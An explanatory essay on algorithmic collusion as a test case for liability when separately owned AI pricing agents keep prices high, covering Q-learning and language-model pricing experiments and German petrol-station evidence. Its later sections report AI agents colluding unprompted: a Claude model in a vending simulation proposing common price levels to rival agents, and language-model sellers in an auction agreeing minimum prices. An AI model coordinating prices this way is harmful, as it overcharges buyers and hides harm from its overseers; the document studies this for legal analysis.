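# Algorithmic Collusion as a Test Case for Liability for Emergent AI Agent Behaviour

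## What is algorithmic collusion, and why is it used to test liability for AI agents?

Algorithmic collusion is coordination between rival sellers, through their pricing software, that keeps prices higher than they would be under competition. Sometimes people make the arrangement and use the software to carry it out. Lawyers and AI researchers are most interested in cases where nobody makes such an arrangement. Rival firms run separate pricing programs, each designed only to maximise profit, and the programs end up keeping prices high together. Buyers pay more as a result, and it is unclear who should be liable to them. The same problem arises wherever AI agents with different owners interact, so this specialised problem in competition law has become a test case for liability more widely.

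### Two hotels

An invented example has most of the problem in it. Hotels A and B compete for the same guests. Each has bought a pricing agent from a different supplier and has given it one instruction, to maximise profit. A room costs 40 a night to serve, and the agents may charge either 100 or 130. The nightly profits are these:

| | B charges 100 | B charges 130 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 100** | A 6,000, B 6,000 | A 9,000, B 2,700 |
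| **A charges 130** | A 2,700, B 9,000 | A 7,650, B 7,650 |

Each seller earns more tonight by charging 100, whatever the other charges. This makes 100 the competitive price, which is the price each seller sets when it does the best it can against its rivals' current prices and ignores future retaliation. The competitive price is well above the cost of 40, so a comfortable margin does not prove collusion. A price of 130 is supracompetitive, meaning that something holds it above the competitive price.

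After some months the two agents settle on a price of 130. Each hotel now fills 85 rooms instead of 100, and guests overpay by 30 on each of 170 rooms, or 5,100 a night. Lawyers call this sum the overcharge. It does not count the guests who would have taken the other 30 rooms at 100. Because those rooms are now empty, the hotels' joint profit rises by only 3,300.

If the two managers had met and agreed on 130, they would have formed a cartel, a group of rivals who agree not to compete. In a 2026 essay, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp writes that a well-functioning cartel charges what a single monopolist would charge. Here that price is 130, at which one owner of both hotels would earn 15,300 a night, compared with 12,000 at 100. In tacit collusion, rivals reach the same price without an agreement by watching and responding to each other's prices. An agent that cuts its price from 130 to 100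 gains 1,350 on the first night. If the other agent follows on the second, each hotel then earns 1,650 a night less than at 130 for as long as the low prices last.

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, uses this link between a firm's price today and its rivals' prices tomorrow to define collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. A high price alone is not collusion. If a government imposed a minimum room rate of 130, guests would pay as much as under a cartel, but nobody would have colluded.

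The hotels' agents are learning agents, which are software that chooses actions toward a goal and changes its behaviour with experience or by reasoning about it. Autonomous algorithmic collusion occurs when separately run learning agents reach supracompetitive prices that no person designed or told them to reach. It is a case of emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of agents and which nobody specified in any of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, adds that such patterns can form where no single party sees the whole. For example, Manager A sees only A's own prices and profits, which both look good.

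Emergent pricing can also produce absurd results. *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2017) describes how pricing software on Amazon raised the price of a book, *The Making of a Fly*, to $23,698,655.93. Nobody planned that price either, but it is hard to see who could have profited from it. The hotels' price of 130 is troublesome because the hotels can profit from it.

### Four scenarios, one test case

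Most of the legal discussion uses Ezrachi and Stucke's classification, which has four scenarios. Each describes a different way the hotels might have arrived at 130.

In the *messenger* scenario, the managers agree on a price of 130 and program their software to hold it and watch for cheating, so the software is a tool of an ordinary cartel. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged David Topkins, who had agreed with other sellers to fix poster prices on Amazon Marketplace and to use pricing algorithms to do it. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance*, a law-firm note from April 2026, describes a 2016 British case, also about posters, in which two sellers set their repricing software to undercut every rival except each other. When the software failed, their employees wrote emails about it ("Presume your software is broken"), and the emails revealed the arrangement.

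*Hub and spoke* describes rivals who hand their pricing to a common partner. Suppose hotels A and B both subscribed to one pricing service, sent it their private booking data and charged what it recommended. Each hotel, a spoke, has an agreement with the service, the hub. The dispute is over whether the hotels also have an agreement with each other, which lawyers call the rim. The prominent American disputes over RealPage's rental software and Cendyn's hotel software concern a shared system of this kind.

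In the *predictable agent* scenario, the managers have no common supplier and no agreement. Each separately installs software that reacts in a fixed and visible way, for instance by matching any price cut at once. Each knows that prices will probably rise if the rival does the same, and may want that outcome.

The original example is a case of *digital eye*, in which each firm sets its agent a target such as profit and the agent finds the means by experiment. In Ezrachi and Stucke's version, the developers foresee tacit collusion as one of many possible results, though not necessarily the most likely, and cannot tell when it will start or how long it will last. Because they foresee the possibility, it could be argued that they were careless even if nobody intended collusion.

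In their summary, a US court need not examine the effects of conduct that is illegal *per se*, while under the *rule of reason* it weighs harm against benefit.

| Scenario | Evidence of agreement | Part played by intention | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Strong | Limited | Illegal per se |
| Hub and spoke | Mixed | Helps to show purpose and likely effect | Per se or rule of reason |
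| Predictable agent | None | Shows motive and awareness | Possible under the US ban on unfair practices or the EU rules on dominant firms |
| Digital eye | None | No evidence of any | Unclear |

The test case is the digital eye, in which the two hotels have different suppliers and have never communicated. A ruling against a poster cartel, or against landlords who share a pricing system, does not settle it, because the court in those disputes had a human arrangement or a common system to examine.

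The categories are less distinct than the table suggests. *Eturas*, a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, concerned a Lithuanian booking platform that capped the discounts travel agencies could give. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) classifies it under the predictable agent, while a March 2026 law-firm summary on Mondaq classifies it under hub and spoke, which seems the better fit, since one platform stood between all the agencies. Ezrachi and Stucke specify that a digital eye works under limits forbidding illegal acts such as price fixing, and they note in a footnote that without such limits the scenario would resemble the messenger. That is hard to reconcile with their own account of the messenger, which begins with people agreeing. The hotels' agents had no such limits, yet that example still involves no agreement.

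### Where the idea came from

The idea that firms might learn to act like a cartel predates pricing algorithms. In *Prices Under Monopoly and Competition* (1941), the economist Tibor Scitovsky remarked that firms that learn from experience will sooner or later "act as though in combination with one another". Hovenkamp quotes this line to show that concern about oligopoly, a market with few sellers, is older than AI.

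Computer scientists came to the subject through electronic commerce. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces this research to Greenwald and Kephart's 1999 work on automated pricing, which let firms compete at machine speed and closely linked monitoring rivals to retaliating against them. Ezrachi and Stucke recall when supermarket clerks stamped prices on cans and a pricing decision could take weeks or months to carry out. By 2017, 53 per cent of retailers responding to a European Commission inquiry cited by Brambilla tracked competitors' prices online, and 67 per cent of those used automatic software to do so. These figures do not measure how many retailers used agents that learned how to respond to the prices they tracked.

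The legal argument took shape during the 2010s. Harrington dates his first statement of it to 2012. Mehra (2016), in *Antitrust and the Robo-Seller*, used the term "robo-seller" for software that takes over gathering market intelligence and setting prices. He argued that such software would be better than people at keeping prices high without communicating, and so would widen an existing gap in antitrust law. He added that robo-sellers leave no trail of emails between sales staff to use as proof, and that the threat of prison, which deters human price-fixers, has no effect on them. In a short version for Temple Law School's *Coming to a Mall Near You*, he wrote that the outcome may be anticompetitive while "the human element showing intent will have vanished".

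Ezrachi and Stucke's four scenarios separated this problem from easier ones. By 2017 both the European competition commissioner and the acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission had given speeches on pricing algorithms. Harrington's article, published online at the start of 2019, then presented the digital eye scenario as a story about two managers. Each adopts a learning program without knowing that the other has done so or understanding how the program works. Profits dip at first, but later both prices and profits rise, and each manager independently decides to keep the program. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US rule against cartels, requires an agreement, meaning a meeting of minds between separate firms. Harrington concluded that the two firms had therefore not broken it, but he thought the law should change.

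According to the summary on Mondaq, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority now lists four routes to algorithmic collusion that match Ezrachi and Stucke's categories almost one for one, with "autonomous AI coordination" in place of the digital eye.

### Why lawyers use it as a test

Harm that arises between agents tends to be hard to sue over, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes several obstacles. A fault may spread through a network of well-behaved agents until there is no proximate cause, meaning no cause close enough to the harm for the law to act on. Every component may work as specified, which leaves no defect to support a product defect claim. Some harms appear only as a statistical pattern across a population, so no single incident supports a claim.

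Pricing cases share several of these problems, but a court can measure the harm as a sum of money. The hotels' overcharge of 5,100 a night comes to about 1.86 million a year. The example assumes a competitive price, but in a real market someone must estimate it, and the two sides will disagree about the estimate. The court can also easily identify who gained, because the hotels keep the extra profit.

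Every other feature of the case is hard to handle with the usual approach. Hotel A is allowed to buy pricing software, watch Hotel B's public rates and charge 130, and B is allowed to do the same. A court would not ordinarily condemn either hotel's conduct on its own. Control is also divided among several firms. The hotels are the deployers, the firms that use an agent in their own business. Each has a supplier, which sells or runs the pricing software, and there may also be a model developer, which trained the general AI model on which the agent runs. A case about two hotels can therefore involve six firms, none of which controlled the outcome alone.

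No person at those firms formed the plan either, which makes the ordinary grounds of responsibility hard to apply. A person acts with intention when the harm is their purpose, or when they know it is practically certain to follow. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take against a foreseeable harm. Strict liability is responsibility for harm without proof of intention or carelessness. Vicarious liability is responsibility for what another does on one's behalf, such as an employer's responsibility for an employee's acts. On the facts given, no manager intended the price of 130. It is debatable whether a manager should have foreseen it, and whether the law can treat an agent like an employee for vicarious liability.

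It is disputed whether pricing is an existing instance of harm between AI agents that no person intended, let alone the clearest one. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) lists price collusion as a real-world case, in which algorithms in Germany's petrol market and in online retail "independently learned" to collude and so created a "liability gap". Brambilla, writing in the same year, finds no documented case in which self-learning pricing algorithms colluded by themselves, and no European authority that has penalised one. Both can be right only if they mean different things by a case. High prices after firms adopt software do not by themselves prove that the agents sustain those prices by reward and punishment. Harrington wrote "We do not know" about markets outside the simulations.

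Newer reports do not close the gap. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test that the company Andon Labs reported in February 2026. The language model Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, proposed common price levels to rival agents and later wrote that its coordination had worked. No person had asked it to collude. But this happened in an evaluation, and the agent sent its rivals open proposals, which the hotels' agents never did. Prosecutors would look for such messages as evidence of collusion between human managers.

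The flash crash of 2010, which *A Criminology of Machines* also lists, is another candidate for the clearest case. High-frequency trading programs reacted to one another and contributed to a sudden fall of about a trillion dollars in share values. The crash certainly happened, but it is a less useful test than algorithmic collusion because a crash is over before the firms involved can decide whether to let it continue. A hotel manager can check the room rate every morning and leave the pricing agent running.

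Lawyers disagree about whether the law has a gap to fill. Hovenkamp holds that algorithmic collusion requires human participation, and that liability depends on what those people agreed to do. On that view, the two hotels owe nothing. Nine years before writing *Agentic AI can run amok* (June 2026), a Mint columnist predicted that profit-seeking algorithms would learn to collude and that the law would be unable to reach them. He now thinks the danger is that a legal doctrine may apply too broadly.

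## How do pricing agents come to keep prices high without being told to?

When both hotels charge 130, either agent could earn more tonight by cutting its price to 100. Any account of algorithmic collusion has to explain why neither does. The usual explanation in economics is that the other agent would retaliate. In other cases, the agent never learns that a cut would earn it more. The difference matters for liability because these mechanisms vary in how much they resemble a plan, meaning a course of action chosen in advance for its expected result.

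### The repeated game

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to earlier rounds. Suppose Hotel B charges 130 as long as Hotel A does, but will switch to 100 permanently if A ever cuts its price. Economists call this a grim-trigger strategy. Hotel A can stay at 130 and earn 7,650 every night, or cut its price and earn 9,000 on the first night and 6,000 every night after.

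The better choice depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the weight a seller gives to tomorrow's profit relative to today's. With a discount factor of 0.9, a profit of 100 counts as 90 if it comes tomorrow and as 81 if it comes the night after. A constant nightly profit that goes on for ever is worth that profit divided by (1 − δ). Staying at 130 therefore pays when

7,650 / (1 − δ) ≥ 9,000 + 6,000 × δ / (1 − δ),

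which simplifies to

δ ≥ (9,000 − 7,650) / (9,000 − 6,000) = 0.45.

Hotels that set prices every night meet this condition easily. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, the discount factor from one night to the next is about 0.9997.

Even a one-night punishment can deter a price cut. Suppose each hotel charges 130 if last night's two prices were the same and 100 if they differed. When A cuts its price, both hotels charge 100 the next night and return to 130 the night after. A gains 1,350 on the first night and loses 1,650 on the second, so the cut is not profitable if δ is at least 1,350/1,650, or about 0.82. This rule fits in a table with four rows, and it keeps the price at 130 as long as both hotels follow it.

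The calculation shows that a price of 130 can last, but not how the hotels would reach it. If both agents always charge 100, neither gains by changing, so 100 is stable too. Cartel members settle on the higher price by talking. In Ezrachi and Stucke's predictable agent scenario, a manager has a plan: he writes the four-row rule into the software and hopes that the rival will do the same. In their digital eye scenario, the software has to find such a rule itself.

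### Learning to punish by trial and error

Most of the research uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning from experience. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit the agent will earn, with later profit discounted, if it charges that price in that situation and prices as well as it can afterwards. If two hotels each choose between two prices, and a situation is the pair of prices they charged last night, each hotel's table has four rows and two columns.

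After each night the agent updates one cell:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

In this formula, s is the situation, a is the price the agent charged, π is the profit it earned and s′ is the next situation. The last term is the highest estimate in the row for s′. The learning rate α sets how far one night's result moves the estimate. For example, the learning rate might be 0.1, the discount factor 0.95 and the current estimate 150,000 for charging 130 after a night when both hotels charged 130. If both charge 130 again and the agent earns 7,650, the new estimate is 0.9 × 150,000 + 0.1 × (7,650 + 0.95 × 150,000), or 150,015. The true value of earning 7,650 every night is 153,000, so the agent needs many more nights to learn it.

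The agent usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks one at random, because it learns nothing about prices it never tries. Computer scientists call these random choices exploration. The formula includes the rival's price only as part of the situation, as it might include the weather, and does not refer to the rival's profit or to cooperation.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two of these agents into a simulated market. The agents sold similar but not identical products, were given no information about demand and could react only to the last period's prices. They chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price of about 1.47 to slightly above the monopoly price of about 1.92. Each table therefore had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The agents began by pricing at random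 and explored less over time.

Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions. The economists ended a session when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. With settings in the middle of the range, sessions lasted 850,000 periods on average, or more than 2,300 years at one price a day. The agents started raising prices much earlier, but the time scale is a serious weakness of the experiment as a model of a real market.

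The economists compared results using the profit gain, which is the agents' average profit minus the competitive profit, divided by the monopoly profit minus the competitive profit. It is 0 under full competition and 1 when the sellers earn as much as a monopolist. If each hotel earned 7,155 a night, the profit gain would be (7,155 − 6,000) / (7,650 − 6,000), or 0.70. Calvano and colleagues found gains between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. In the combination they examined most closely, the gain was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

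High profits could also come from agents that had failed to learn, so the economists removed the conditions under which punishment works. Agents with no memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, made modest gains. When the economists lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the gain fell to 0.16, and part of that gain came from the limited choice of prices.

They also tested the punishment directly. Once the agents had finished learning, the economists forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other agent cut its own price in the next period, typically from 1.78 to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The first agent also priced low when it regained control, although its rival's last price had still been high. In most cases both prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first agent's discounted profit more than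 95 per cent of the time, usually by 3 to 4 per cent.

After a small forced price cut, both agents lowered their prices further before raising them again. Prices that were only drifting back to their earlier level would not have fallen further first, so punishment is the better explanation. Grim-trigger strategies, which respond to any price cut by keeping prices low indefinitely, never appeared. An agent that explores will eventually cut its price by accident, and two grim-trigger agents would then have been stuck with low prices for a long time.

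The learned table has some features of a plan. The agent gives up profit now because it assigns a higher value to what follows, and it has a response ready for a price cut that may never come. But it has no aim of keeping prices high together with its rival and no model of how the rival decides. An engineer looking at the table's 3,375 numbers would probably have to simulate a price cut, as the economists did, to discover the punishment. The responses also differed greatly between sessions, so the agents did not learn one standard scheme that a programmer could have predicted in detail.

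In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) examine whether collusion originates with the people who choose the agents' settings. In their model, two designers each choose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learning agent, with ten possible values for each setting. The study simulated all one million pairings over 40,000 rounds. When each designer's settings were the best response to the other's, prices were erratic and only slightly above the competitive level. A designer interested only in their own profit would abandon the settings that earned the two firms the most combined profit. The paper concludes that strong algorithmic collusion requires designers to collude explicitly.

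The simulations don't fully support that conclusion. Carissimo and colleagues count profits from the first round and never let exploration fade, so learning lowers the profits they measure, whereas Calvano and colleagues count only what the agents earn after they have learned. A firm that trains its agent in a simulator before using it is somewhere between the two. Designers might also choose compatible settings without contacting each other, and in Calvano and colleagues' market a wide range of settings produced high profits.

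### High prices without punishment

Prices can also stay high because agents learn badly. In the hotel example, suppose each agent has no memory of past prices, maximises only tonight's profit and keeps one profit estimate for each of the two prices. Its estimate for 100 is 6,000, learned on nights when both hotels charged 100. Its estimate for 130 is 7,650, learned on nights when both charged 130. The learning rate is 0.2.

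One night A's agent tries 100 while B charges 130. A's agent earns 9,000, and its estimate for 100 rises to 6,600, which is still below its estimate of 7,650 for 130. B's agent earns only 2,700, and its estimate for 130 falls to 6,660, which is still above its estimate of 6,000 for 100. The next night both charge 130 again. A's agent has made a mistake, since it could earn 9,000 every night by charging 100 against a rival that stays at 130, and neither agent has punished the other. Its estimate for 100 is out of date because it comes mostly from nights when B was also charging 100.

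In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) found that agents of this kind, which have no memory and learn only about the price they have just charged, settled on high prices. The outcome changed substantially when the economists gave the agents the information that lower prices bring more sales. An agent with this information can infer that a hotel that filled 85 rooms at 130 would have filled at least as many at 100. Calvano and colleagues' agents, which were also memoryless, came close to competing without it. Exploration probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Carissimo and colleagues classify Asker and co-authors' agents as not exploring, and an agent that rarely tries 100 against a rival at 130 has few chances to correct a wrong estimate of what 100 would earn.

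Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, showed how two agents' mistakes can become linked, which they called spontaneous coupling. If A's agent keeps charging 100, B's estimate for 130 falls until B's agent switches to 100 as well. Because the agents tend to move together, each learns about either price mainly when both are charging it. Carissimo and colleagues note that coupling leads to lasting cooperation only for a narrow range of settings in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-choice game of which the hotels' table is an example. Coupling involves no plan, because neither agent's high price depends on an expected response from the other.

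Sales figures can mislead an agent in a similar way. Given the profits in the hotel table, A sells 85 rooms when both hotels charge 130, 100 rooms when both charge 100, and 150 when only A charges 100. If A cuts its price from 130 to 100 and B does not, A gains 65 bookings. But if the two prices have always moved together, A has only ever gained 15 bookings from a cut, and an agent that ignores B's price will conclude that guests hardly care about price. Calvano and colleagues mention earlier research on hotel-style revenue software that found this "collusion by mistake".

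Wu and Zeevi (2026) analysed sellers that ignore their rivals in this way, which they call oblivious, in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*. Each seller estimates how its sales depend on its own price, charges the price that looks best and adds a small random variation to keep learning. If the variation fades too quickly, prices can settle anywhere in a continuous range, depending on chance. In three simulated runs of the same market, one ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between. If the sellers keep varying their prices enough, prices move to the competitive level.

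Wu and Zeevi also found that a seller that takes its rivals' prices into account earns more than one that ignores them, and that the market becomes competitive when all sellers do so. Ignoring rivals is therefore not a dependable way to collude. But a firm switches only if it notices that it could earn more, and a hotel manager whose profits already look good may not investigate. An agent that ignores its rivals cannot be planning to coordinate with them, because its model of the market does not include them.

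In these examples at least one seller could earn more by pricing differently. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that capable agents can also keep prices high without punishing each other. In their proof, one seller uses a learning algorithm whose average regret shrinks towards zero, which means that in the long run no fixed price would have earned it much more, given what its rivals charged. A second seller chooses prices that do well against that algorithm. Prices end up far above the competitive level, even if the second seller never responds to anything the first one does.

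Suppose two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make, and each buyer takes the cheaper one. Competition would push the price almost to zero. But suppose the second seller draws its price at random between 0 and 100 each day. If the first charges p, it wins the sale with probability (100 − p)/100 and earns p(100 − p)/100 on average, which is highest at a price of 50. The second seller makes the sale whenever its random price is below 50, so it too earns more than it would under competition. The first seller's algorithm does what an honest competitor would want it to do. Only the second seller could be planning to keep prices high, and only if it understands why its random pricing has that effect.

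Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a financial market in which Q-learning agents traded on private information about an asset. Heavy trading by one agent moves the price and leaves less profit for the others, so the agents earn more as a group if they all trade cautiously. They learned to do this in two ways, depending on how much random trading outsiders did. When there was little random trading, the agents learned to respond to unusual price movements by trading aggressively, which served as a punishment. When there was a great deal, they could not detect one another's behaviour from the price, but they still became cautious because unlucky losses made aggressive trading look worse than it was, and they stopped trying it before further trials could correct that estimate.

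The economists called the trigger strategy artificial intelligence and the shared bias artificial stupidity. The trigger strategy resembles a plan to the same limited extent as the punishments that Calvano and colleagues' agents learned, and the shared bias does not resemble one at all. Yet both produce unusually high profits, so an investigator who sees only the profits could not tell which mechanism produced them.

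### Agents that write down their reasons

Q-learning agents need so much training that a firm might never use one to set prices. Language models avoid this problem because they are trained in advance on general text. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests them in essentially the same market that Calvano and colleagues used. The latest version, from August 2026, adds tests with a newer model.

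In the main experiment, two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw the prices, and its own sales and profits, for the last 100 periods, but not the formula for demand. The economists told each agent to maximise its user's long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was also software. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Because a language model keeps no memory from one call to the next, each agent wrote down its plans and insights every period and read them in the next.

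The economists compared two versions of the instructions that differed in only a few lines, running each version 21 times. The cautious version repeated the aim of maximising profit and added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The exploratory version allowed risky experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

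Prices rose above the competitive level of 1.47 under both versions of the instructions. With the exploratory version, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods. The cautious version led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and to profits close to the monopoly level. The difference does not seem to come from the agents' knowledge. When the economists asked new agents whether pricing below the competitor would typically sell more, the answer was yes all 20 times under each version.

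In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the cautious instructions with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79, still above the competitive level. The average profits correspond to a gain of about 0.43 on Calvano and colleagues' measure, lower than the gain of about 0.55 for GPT-4 under the exploratory instructions.

The wording of instructions also affects how agents bid in auctions. Fish and colleagues tested auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. They reminded some agents that lower bids mean higher profits when they win, and others that higher bids win more often. The first reminder produced an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, while the second produced 0.6 per cent, which is close to full competition. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reran the pricing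 experiment with the model DeepSeek-V3.1 before testing ways to prevent collusion. The cautious instructions again led to higher prices. The average was above the competitive price, and 76 per cent of runs ended above it. Under the exploratory instructions, the average was below the competitive price, and only 29 per cent of runs ended above it.

The agents' written plans suggest that they may keep prices high to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to sample sentences about avoiding a price war than to ones about starting one. One plan advised against sharp price drops in order "to prevent a price war and potential loss in profit". Such sentences were more common under the cautious instructions. Agents with those instructions also wrote more about maintaining prices, while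 agents with the exploratory instructions wrote more about undercutting.

The reasons a language model writes down may have little to do with what determines its output. To check, the economists returned to early points in the finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and had it set a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 per cent of the monopolist's margin over cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The text therefore affects the price in the direction a human reader would expect. But the effect is small, and fewer than 3 sentences in 1,000 mention price wars, so concern about price wars accounts for only part of the high prices.

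The evidence for punishment is weaker than in the Q-learning experiment. Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tended to follow its competitor's last price. When the competitor's price was 1 higher, the agent's price in the next period was about 0.10 higher under the cautious instructions and 0.02 higher under the exploratory ones. They interpret this as consistent with reward and punishment. However, a seller that isn't punishing anyone also benefits from charging more when its rival does, because it loses fewer customers. The forced price cut in Calvano and colleagues' experiment distinguishes between these explanations better than a correlation can.

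In the repeated game, sellers who care less about the future find it harder to keep prices high, and Calvano and colleagues' agents behaved accordingly. Fish and colleagues tested this with their own agents by changing the exploratory instructions to tell them that earlier profit is always better than later profit. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. This might mean that the agents do not reason about future retaliation in the way the theory assumes. But the instructions did not specify how much to discount later profit, and in the hotel example sellers can discount tomorrow's profit by more than half and still sustain the high price.

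These agents come much closer to having a plan than a Q-learning agent does. The economists required them to write plans, so the existence of the text proves little. But the notes describe a policy and the result it should avoid, and changing them changes the price. In a separate test with a single seller, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes and in only 6 of 12 when the economists erased them each period. The notes still describe a policy for only one seller. A cautious human manager could write the same sentence about price wars without having agreed to anything, so its value as legal evidence is a separate question.

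### Agents that can talk to each other

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated auction in which agents could also send messages. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds. They submitted sealed bids and asking prices, and the price of each trade was halfway between the two. The instructions told each agent to maximise its total profit and explained how to send optional messages, but gave no reason to send any.

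Many of the sellers proposed a cartel. They suggested minimum prices, asked the others to confirm them and arranged to take turns at making the best sale. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to the other sellers, "We must stay firm and not undercut." An analyst model scored each game out of 10 for illegality. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19 per cent for xAI's Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for its successor, Grok 4.

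Those percentages deserve caution, partly because the analyst, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the models in the auction. Some of the high scores went to messages between a seller and a buyer, such as an offer to ask 70 if the buyer would bid 70. This may be no more than bargaining, although in a sealed auction it can shut out other traders. The instructions also described each agent as a mere "execution algorithm" and said that another system handled risk checks, which may have made the models less careful.

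The messages between sellers are much harder to interpret innocently. When an agent proposes a minimum price for everyone, it sets out a joint course of action, gives its purpose and invites the others to accept. This is an actual plan, and no person told the agents to make one. The pricing agents studied by Calvano and colleagues and by Fish and colleagues could not have made such a proposal, because they could communicate only through their prices.

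## Does it happen outside simulations, and how robust is it?

In a simulation, economists can force an agent to cut its price and record how its rival responds. In a real market they see only the prices, and they often don't know which sellers use pricing software, so field studies depend on indirect signs. Economists who find high prices must still work out whether separate agents reached them, the sellers shared a system, or something else caused them.

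### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government unit since 2013. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these reports to study what happened after pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017.

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the economists looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarise the method in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They used four measures, which were how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, how strongly it reacted to the oil price, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures had their sharpest shift within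 the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017. In an earlier version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three measures and counted about 30 per cent, so the list of adopters depends noticeably on the method.

A well-managed station may buy software and also raise its margin for unrelated reasons. To isolate the software's effect, the economists used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it, reasoning that headquarters often helps stations pay for new technology. This works only if the brand's decision affects a station's margin through the software alone. If a brand changed its pricing policy at the same time, the estimate would include the effect of that change too.

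On this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, but only at stations with competitors. If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent. In the 2021 version, margins at pairs of stations did not change when one adopted, but rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38 per cent, when both did. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) had found the same pattern but put that increase at 28 per cent.

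In the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues took the delay as a sign that the software was learning not to compete, but an update from a supplier could equally explain it. The data end in December 2018, which leaves only about six months of higher margins for a pair that adopted in mid-2017.

Once both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This looks like punishment for cutting prices, but a station would also respond this way if it only wanted to avoid losing customers to a cheaper neighbour.

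The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody outside the industry knows which program each station ran. Harrington (2024) writes that stations across Germany widely adopted the software of one supplier, a2i Systems. Neighbouring stations may therefore have had the same supplier, and if it pooled their data, they shared a system. They may instead have run separate copies that each learned only from its own station's sales, or bought from different suppliers, as the two hotels did. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they cannot tell whether rivals used the same software. The study is good evidence that pricing software weakened competition between neighbouring stations. This result is consistent with autonomous collusion but does not establish it.

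Swedish petrol stations provide a counterexample. Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, found that stations using AI had somewhat lower margins on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. Three of the four major Swedish chains used fixed-rule algorithms from outside suppliers, so an AI station would often have faced a rule-based rival rather than another learning agent. This may explain part of the difference from Germany.

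### Online shops, Amazon sellers and landlords

Software can also raise prices without collusion. Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine from five large online retailers, with more than 3.5 million observations in total. Some retailers could change their prices much more often than others, and the faster ones appeared to use automatic rules that responded to rivals' prices.

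An invented example shows why unequal speed matters. Two online pharmacies buy the same tablets for 5 a pack. At equal prices, each sells 40 packs a day. A pharmacy loses 4 of those sales to its rival for every 1 it charges above the rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, each charges 15 and earns 400 a day.

Now suppose that pharmacy B reprices every hour and pharmacy A only once a week. B's software always picks the price that earns B the most given A's current price, so when A raises its price, B raises its own by half as much. A's manager knows this and charges 20, and B then charges 17.50. A sells 30 packs and earns 450, while B sells 50 and earns 625. Buyers pay more, although B has not threatened anyone. B would also follow a price cut by A, but only because that earns B more on the same day. An observer could easily mistake B's quick responses for punishment.

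Brown and MacKay found in their model that simple pricing algorithms can raise prices in this way even when the sellers compete. MacKay (2022) argues in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that the harm comes from standard features of software already in wide use. The retailers' unequal speed was observed, but its effect on prices depends on the model. Unequal speed alone does not explain the German results well, because margins there did not rise when only one of two stations adopted algorithmic pricing.

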